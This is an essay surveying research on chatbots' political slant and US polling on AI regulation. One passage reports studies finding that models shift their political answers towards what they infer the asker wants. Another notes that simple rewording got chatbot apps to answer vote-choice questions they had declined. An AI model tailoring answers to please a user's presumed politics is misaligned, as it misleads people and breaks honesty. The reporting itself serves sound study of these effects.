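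The main criticism of the Post's test is that 30 words leave little room for a second side. A critic who reran the questions on GPT-5.5 with the Post's instructions got much the same result. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without the Post's other writing instructions it fell to 34%. It fell to 16% when the critic then dropped questions where the Post had assigned a party a position that few of its voters held, such as one on whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Claude's share fell from 38% in the rerun to zero.

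The criticism is convincing about one-sidedness, since few people ask a chatbot for a 30-word verdict, but some lean remains. The critic also had AI models score the answers for subtler preferences, and on the final set of questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still favoured the left to some degree. GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides and then mildly favoured one.

### Who the model thinks is asking

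The same model can also give different political answers to different people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the 500 questions from past Pew surveys on which the parties had differed most. For each question, they measured how far Democrats' and Republicans' answers would each have to move along the scale, on average, to match the model's (the Wasserstein distance). For example, if a model chose "strongly support", and half of Democrats had chosen that and the other half the next option, the distance from Democrats would be half a step.

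With no information about who was asking, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. All six models were then closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%.

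Törnberg and Schimmel explain this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They argue that a model responds to a bare multiple-choice question as if the asker were an academic or a pollster who wants a liberal answer. When the researchers asked the models which answer the asker hoped for, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a model's account of its own reasoning is not always reliable.

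A model might instead take the sentence about being a conservative Republican as a request to answer like one. One of the researchers' arguments against this is that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. That is weak evidence, because a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same conservative answers, whatever causes the shift.

The researchers also tested personas of a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", none with stated politics. These changed the answers far less than the conservative Republican persona did. So the left lean is probably not just a product of academic testing, and most users who don't mention their politics would probably see it too. Users who do mention their politics may get very different answers. A Democrat and a Republican who disagree about whether ChatGPT is woke could both be accurately describing what it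 told them.

### Grok's reputation and its answers

In 2025, Grok's answers did not match its reputation, but tests disagreed about the size of the mismatch. Readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study rated xAI's models second most left-leaning. At about the same time, Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* found Grok 3 closer to the centre than other leading models on four political quizzes. A later study, described in PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*, asked five models about ten polarising statements and found that Grok's judgments were much like those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

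Musk tried to change this. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. The New York Times asked Grok a set of political questions before and after that summer's updates. By 11 July, according to the data site FlowingData, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Brookings later found a clear shift to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still placed Grok among "establishment liberals".

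These mixed movements help to explain why one test can put Grok in the centre and another on the left. Stray and colleagues found that its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and affirmative action and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leans cancelled out in the average, so a different choice of issues could have put Grok on either side. Its leans also roughly cancelled out in the Post's results, where it took one side in 73% of its answers and divided those fairly evenly between left and right. Gemini, by contrast, was balanced because it nearly always gave both sides.

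By October 2026, at least one test had found the political slant that Grok's reputation would predict. The research studio Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps at first declined to answer the same question, but Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple rewording got them to answer.

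The newer versions of Grok are probably further right than those of early 2025, but no one has published results from the same test on every version. Convovo's test also forces a choice, so a model with a slight preference for the Republican in every race would get the same result as one with a strong preference.

### Slant and error

A lean in either direction may make an answer unfair or incomplete, but it does not show that the answer is wrong. Whether to abolish the death penalty depends on how much weight someone gives to mercy, retribution and the risk of executing an innocent person, and no fact settles that. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions like this. Stray and colleagues did so deliberately, asking whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing.

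An accurate answer to a factual question may favour one party. Hall accepts that readers can see a correct statement as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. An answer that takes no side can also be absurd. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide.

Fact-checks of social media posts raise the same problem. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.7 million fact-check requests that X users made in 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and by the public. Perhaps Republican accounts posted more false claims, or perhaps the chatbots, the fact-checkers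 and the public share a bias. Only checking the claims themselves could settle this, and the chatbots were far from perfect at that. On a sample of 100 posts, each agreed with human fact-checkers a little over half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

Most people never test a chatbot for slant, but many will hear that one is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how hearing this affects a chatbot's influence. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. About 93% held at least one. Each of the 2,144 participants then had a short conversation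 with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- A control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The message did not mention a direction.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that it contained a lot of left-leaning material from universities and the mainstream media, and Democrats that it contained a lot of right-leaning material from cable news and X.
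- A fourth group read the same message and also learned about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump.

The facts about Altman were all true, so the researchers could make the same chatbot look hostile to either party without lying. The chatbot had the same instructions regardless of the warning, so any difference between the groups must have started with what people believed about the chatbot.

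ChatGPT kept most of its influence even over the fourth group, who had just read that it was against them. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points in the control group. The researchers report this difference as a 28% reduction in persuasion, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22% in the fourth group and 34% in the control group.

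The third group's agreement fell by 0.93 points, so the details about Altman added very little to the effect of the claim about training data, and the small difference could be chance. The general warning had almost no effect. People seem to have reacted more to being told that the bias favoured the other party than to the possibility of bias. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before a model tried to change their minds.

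The effect was about the same in both parties. In the control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, as one would expect after three years of complaints about woke AI. The warnings raised that belief in both parties and removed most of the difference between them. Attacks on a chatbot from the left could therefore work as well as attacks from the right. Some left-wing organisers have already started a "QuitGPT" campaign urging people to cancel their subscriptions.

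In the transcripts, people resisted a message from the other side, as Zaller's account predicts. The researchers had an AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, with little sign that they had stopped listening. The warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and slightly lowered their trust in all chatbots, though it was only about ChatGPT and others like it.

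The main limitation is that the experiment tested one chatbot, on economic questions, in a single sitting. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the effect of the warning may fade. They also wrote the warnings themselves, in a measured tone. A voter who hears the same claim from Trump would also receive a party cue, which could strengthen the effect among Republicans and weaken or even reverse it among Democrats. Outside an experiment, people who think a chatbot is against them may never open it, in which case it could not influence them at all.

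### Choosing a chatbot from one's own side

Some people will look for a chatbot that shares their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two fact-checking chatbots built from the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the politics of its sources. The researchers did not tell participants that the bots had a political side, but they did name some of the outlets each one used, including The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot.

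In one of the two studies, 293 people chose which bot to use. The left bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. There were only about 106 conservatives, so the true figure for them could be anywhere from 55% to 73%. Even so, conservatives were clearly less likely than liberals to choose their own side's bot. Some may have considered Breitbart or Newsmax unreliable, or known the left bot's outlets better. The study also offered no neutral bot, so people who would have preferred one had to pick a side.

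The choice made little difference. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the bot and rated the headlines again. In the other study, 412 people used both bots, one after the other. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points on average, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. Bots that shared the user's politics were barely more effective. The clearest exception was that true headlines that suited the other party gained less trust when users also saw the bot as politically distant.

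People also believed the bots when the bots were wrong. In the same study, a bot that mistakenly called a true headline false lowered trust in the headline by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The right bot judged 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left bot, so conservatives who chose their own side's bot ran a slightly higher risk of being misled. Both bots had to consult independent fact-checkers where possible, and a partisan chatbot without that requirement might be much less accurate.

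A bot's politics hardly mattered in He and colleagues' study, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's, a warning about ChatGPT's politics cut its influence by more than a quarter. One likely reason is that He and colleagues left people to work out each bot's leaning themselves, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told them outright that the chatbot might be biased against their side. The tasks also differed, and it is easier to accept a sourced verdict on an unfamiliar headline than to give up a belief about immigration or taxes.

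### Real brands and owners

Few experiments have varied the name of a real chatbot. In the clearest one, Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants learned which model had written them, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks, though not to Perplexity's. Perplexity has no famous owner and has played little part in the arguments over woke AI. A party label can therefore attach to one chatbot without affecting how people react to chatbots in general.

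The records from X support this. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. National surveys have found much smaller party differences in people's familiarity with chatbots, so users of X, which Musk owns, may be unusual. Republicans cannot have chosen Grok because it sided with them in its fact-checks, since it rated their posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Grok's name and owner seem more likely to have attracted them.

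The experiment cannot separate the two, because the name Grok may remind people of Musk, of the posts praising Hitler or of answers they have seen themselves. An unfamiliar name with a national label seems to matter less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that introduced the same kind of chatbot to people as either "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI", each from a different country. After three rounds of conversation on a controversial topic, the chatbot was about as persuasive under either description.

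In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot in September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot spoke openly as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them warmed towards that party by about 4 points more than people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them. This difference had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. None of the conversations noticeably changed people's positions on the issue itself.

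## Surveys on regulation: where the parties agree and where they split

In late September 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. But 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Both results come from the same respondents in a five-day AP-NORC poll, summarised by Labow, so the poll can be cited as evidence either that AI regulation is bipartisan or that it is not.

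AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. The 22-point gap between the parties on pace therefore has a margin of about 6 points, so it is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The Republican majority is less certain, because the true figure could be just under half.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to protecting American workers and promoting technological innovation. Democrats were more likely to rate minimising environmental harm as highly important, while Republicans were more likely to say this about growing the economy and competing with countries such as China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

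The environmental split looks wide in other surveys too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey of 1,320 adults (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the environment. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats drove much of the increase.

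### Three meanings of "bipartisan"

AI regulation could be called bipartisan if a majority in each party supports it, if there is no gap in support between the parties, or if voters in both parties give it the same priority relative to other things they want. A majority in each party probably matters most to anyone trying to pass a law. The gap is a better measure of whether opinion has sorted by party. Priority becomes important when a strict rule would slow growth or have other downsides.

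In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. This was the majority view in both parties, even allowing for a margin of error of about 5.6 points among Republicans, but the parties were 22 points apart.

Few of the other Republicans wanted less regulation. Among Republicans, 31% thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought it had done too much. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, drew a similar conclusion from a poll in May, saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best (Politico, *Poll*, 2026).

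Of the aims AP-NORC asked about, human control has the smallest party gap. But respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them very important, so a Democrat and a Republican who gave the same answer on human control might still disagree about what to give up for it.

### Goals, pace and politicians

The party gap depends heavily on the question, and it is small on broad goals. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran in May. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 76% said they put safety first and 12% innovation.

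*Trump and AI* names neither its sponsor nor its polling firm. Its layout and description of its methods closely match both the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). The institute is a think tank that favours caution on AI, and the polling firm Tavern Research conducted the Demand Progress poll. One polling firm may have worked on all three, but the resemblance does not show who paid for the September survey. On safety, at least, the result is close to that of Fox News, whose pollsters are known.

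The table compares these goals with two questions about pace and three about the government or particular politicians. YouGov (2026) asked about pace between 29 May and 1 June, almost four months before AP-NORC did. The figures are percentages.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Balara, May | 83 | 77 | 6 |
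| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4 | 40 | 36 |
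| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73 | 8 | 65 |

The gaps on goals are small enough that chance could explain most of them. If each poll had about 400 voters from each party, a gap of 6 or 7 points would be close to the margin of error.

By contrast, the question about Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, produced almost as wide a gap on AI as on older issues. On the economy, for example, 84% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought she would have done better. But about 24% of adults thought Harris and Trump would have done about equally well on AI, the highest share for any of the eight issues in the survey.

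In the same survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said Harris would have done a worse job of it. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Republicans wanted more regulation but thought Harris would have handled it worse. Party loyalty may also affect answers about the government's record, since the government in 2026 is Trump's and some Republicans may hear "too little" as a criticism of him.

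The two polls on pace differ mostly among Republicans. Around the start of June, 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with 54% in late September. Between the polls, AI executives called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have adopted his view. But different firms ran the polls and worded the questions differently, so YouGov would have to repeat its question to show whether Republicans had changed their minds.

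The gap also varies with the type of harm. In the Annenberg survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm privacy and data security, while 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected it to harm children's safety online. Those 9-point gaps are less than half the size of the gap on the environment. In an October poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked which dangers were a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans chose rising economic inequality, and 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

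On human extinction, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, three in four voters in each party told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The parties may have moved apart since then. But saying that something could eventually happen takes much less worry than calling it a high risk, and a gap might have appeared in 2023 too if YouGov had asked whether the risk was high.

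### Specific rules

Most Americans support nearly every AI rule that pollsters ask about. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 76% want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77% want schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the disclosure rules in the survey.

The most detailed polling on liability and state laws comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has repeatedly warned against preemption. Its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a focus on Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, plus a national sample. About 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, 76% wanted employers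 to have to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought state governments should be free to regulate AI. Support for regulation was strong among both Trump and Harris voters. In the five Republican states, support for liability tended to be above the national average.

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% of adults chose the federal government and 15% the states, with the rest unsure. The share choosing the states was the same in both parties. Voters who prefer a national law can still object to Congress blocking state laws before it has passed one.

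The wording of questions on preemption also affects the results. The institute reported opposition to preemption of about three to one in two polls in 2025. In another that year, it asked whether Congress should put safety measures for children ahead of laws to advance the AI industry, such as preemption, and respondents favored putting children's safety first by nine to one. Part of that larger margin must be support for protecting children, so it is weak evidence of how voters would react to a preemption bill with its own child safety rules.

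Polls on a pause, a more drastic measure, mostly come from groups that want AI development to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, one such group, found in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, reported by Axios, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Republican support for a pause is probably lower today than these totals suggest, since only 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll even thought AI was developing too fast.

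### Safety against the race with China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Pollsters have put this argument to voters in several ways, and support for caution seems to shrink as the wording makes its drawbacks more explicit.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution, though the share was smaller among Republicans than Democrats. Respondents were not told that a careful approach would mean the United States losing its lead, so they could choose caution and still hope to stay ahead.

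Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but Swartz does not say that a majority did. A year earlier, the firm had found that a majority in each party wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Republicans may worry more about losing to China than about a general loss of competitiveness, or their support for regulation may have weakened over the year.

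*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to put keeping the lead first. The poll asked about slowing down rather than about stricter rules, which may have made the downside seem more certain. It also came out while Trump was arguing publicly against a slowdown.

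Voters have not always accepted the argument that it is better for the United States to build superintelligent AI than for China to do so. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute presented this argument in five different questions, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Neither party's leaders had said much about it by then.

A treaty or other agreement with China could in principle reduce the conflict between safety and winning the race, but the parties disagree about international coordination too. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The gap is about 20 points, this time with majorities on opposite sides. Republicans who support safety rules at home may therefore oppose an international version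 of the same rules.

### From opinions to votes

Toscano and Stone also tested whether a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes. They randomly assigned each person a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. People then said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for him or her.

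Support for liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly among their own voters. Democrats opposed candidates who supported preemption, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters reacted very badly to Republican candidates who favoured preemption, but in the states where he did worst, they reacted favourably.

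This reversal is uncertain. The researchers divided people by three types of state, two political sides, two candidate parties and three policies, making 36 combinations. Even if everyone took part and were spread evenly, each combination would have about 170 people and a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The blue-state groups were probably smaller, because most of the states that Toscano and Stone sampled heavily are Republican. The backlash in red states is easier to believe, since Democratic-aligned voters there also disliked Republican candidates who supported preemption.

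Demand Progress asked a related question in November 2025, when Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be put off a Democratic member of Congress who voted for a bill to block those laws. Demand Progress's policy director said Democrats and independents "overwhelmingly" wanted their leaders to fight it, but the figure for Democrats was 56%. The results leave out Republicans, so they can't show that opposition is bipartisan.

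People are generally poor at predicting how an issue will change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers cautiously. Randomisation makes the comparison between candidates fair but doesn't correct these mistaken predictions. Lenz found that policy views rarely changed votes in real campaigns, which is another reason to expect smaller effects at an election than in a survey.

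Neither party seems able to count on AI as an issue to get its supporters to vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans, 39% trusted neither, and most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI.

### How firm the agreement is

Voters may support AI regulation because they see possible benefits and no downside in their daily lives. David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, makes this argument in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), noting that most people do not work in AI. The near-unanimous support for disclosure rules fits this explanation. If it is right, support could fall once opponents told voters about higher prices or lost investment.

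Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. About 70% said they should if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant. The share fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for incorrect help with schoolwork. Voters were evidently weighing the seriousness of the harm rather than simply agreeing to everything.

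Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive thought the government had done too little to regulate it. That group had only 84 people, so the figure is rough.

The answers to the questions about China are harder to dismiss as easy agreement, because Change Research stated a drawback and most voters accepted it. Politico's poll suggests that this willingness has limits, particularly among Trump's voters. A majority in each party seems to support safeguards in general, but there is probably no Republican majority for safeguards that would clearly put China ahead.

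#### Sponsors and wording

Many of the polls on AI regulation come from organisations that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute favours a cautious approach, Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies oppose preemption, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause. A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, through the questions it asks, the options it offers and the results it publicises.

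The answer options in a survey can change even whether Americans appear to like AI. Toscano and Stone offered four descriptions of it: "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" and "exciting". They counted the first two as negative and reported that 71% of voters had a negative view, but a person who finds AI concerning could easily think it will do more good than harm. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more favourable to the industry, asked in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* whether AI would be more helpful or harmful, and got 42% for helpful and 39% for harmful. Annenberg let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 39% expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative.

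The ratings of messages in the institute's survey have a similar problem. Toscano and Stone showed people five statements about AI without naming the speakers:

| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must make moral discernment part of their work | 60 |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich and powerful elite | 44 |
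| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38 |
| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | The United States must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35 |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32 |

Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerating AI. That may be right, but the statements differ in strength as well as direction. Few people would object to engineers having a conscience, while Andreessen's claim is so sweeping that even many who like AI might reject it. More people agreed with Sacks (35%) than disagreed (21%). Removing the names avoided party cues, but the ratings therefore do not show how Republicans would respond if they knew that Sacks was speaking for Trump's administration.

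The institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, says these voters will oppose Republicans who push policies to accelerate AI, which goes further than the full report. The evidence for this is fairly strong on preemption, but on data centres the report found at most an extremely modest effect in red states.

Toscano and Stone answer the charge of bias partly by noting that several respondents complained the survey was too friendly to the industry. This is weak evidence, because people who hate AI are probably the most likely to leave a comment. Stronger evidence comes from organisations with no obvious stake, which also find large majorities for safeguards. Fox News' pollsters, who come from both parties, found that 80% favoured protecting the public over innovation, and about eight in ten people told AP-NORC that human control was highly important. The sponsors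 may exaggerate how strongly people feel, but most people do support safeguards.

#### Weak opinions

Zaller's account predicts that people will make up many of their answers on the spot when an issue is unfamiliar. Polls on AI show signs of this. In *Trump and AI*, 29% of likely voters were not sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and 52% disapproved. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 67% disapproval, and very few people gave no opinion. The difference is probably due more to the answer options in each poll than to any real change in people's views.

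Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart, which gives a measure of how stable opinions are. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. Many people changed their answers, but the correlations are too high for people to have been answering at random.

Annenberg gives no such correlation for its question on regulation. The share of these people who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance. This suggests the total is fairly stable, though many individual changes could have cancelled out. But opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points over the same four months, so opinions on AI can move quickly when an issue gets enough attention.

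The parties' agreement on regulating AI also doesn't just reflect their views on regulation in general. Demand Progress asked likely voters what worried them more about government regulation of AI, then asked the same about business. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer. On business in general, the parties' most common answers were opposite, with 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans choosing the Democrats' most common answer. As of November 2025, at least, the partisan split over business regulation had not extended to AI. It still could, if party leaders persuade voters that AI rules are much like other rules on business.

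#### Low priority at the ballot box

Politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't care very much about an issue. In September 2026, 38% of Americans named prices and inflation as the country's most important problem, according to Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026), while fewer than 1% of voters in that month's New York Times poll said AI or data centres would decide their vote. Nearly eight in ten voters in the May Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but voters can call many issues urgent at once.

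The low priority voters give AI may hurt the chances of a strong law more than it hurts bipartisan support. As long as few people base their vote on AI, legislators in both parties have some freedom to back safety rules without losing supporters, but they can block those rules with equally little risk. Companies and campaign groups that care strongly about the details can then have more influence than the majority. If AI became a major election issue, voters would put more pressure on Congress to act, but they would also hear many more cues from their parties about which rules to support.

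## Message experiments: what changes minds about AI

If AI becomes a bigger election issue, voters will hear many more arguments about it. Survey experiments are the best way to estimate how those arguments change opinions, because researchers choose at random who hears them.

Random selection matters because audiences are usually self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people about the risk of an AI catastrophe before and after they attended a Harvard book talk in March 2026. People who attend such a talk are probably more open to its argument than most voters, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Without a control group, the survey can't show how much of any change came from the argument itself.

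### Three speeches about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political speeches on 11,418 people: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. The survey ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, ending just before the US presidential election. Each person read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement.

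The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and made both sets of predictions and both promises. None of the three named a party.

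Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They also said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
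|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention, and an even larger effect on the reasons people gave. Many people seem to have repeated the argument they had just read, much as Zaller's account predicts. But the statement combined lost jobs, low wages and rich tycoons with a promise of help, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded people.

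Support for particular policies depended less on which statement people read. Redistribution, such as a minimum wage or a universal income, became slightly more popular after each of the three statements, including the optimistic one, perhaps because reading anything about AI reminded people of policies they already liked. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

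The petition results measure whether people said they would sign. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would, but only about 3% signed when they got the link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to stated intentions, so nobody knows whether the speeches affected actual signing.

People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Some gave up, particularly younger, poorer and less educated people, so the remaining readers differed slightly from the control group. The researchers adjusted for this and got slightly stronger results. They also report that the effects roughly doubled among people who made few mistakes on the questions, and suggest that their main estimates may be too low. I find this less convincing because the control group had no such questions. The researchers could remove careless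 readers only from the other groups, so they were no longer comparing randomly assigned groups.

### Did the speeches bring people together?

Battiston and colleagues conclude that the speeches reduced polarization. People tended to move away from their earlier views. The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who were initially optimistic, and the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention among initial pessimists.

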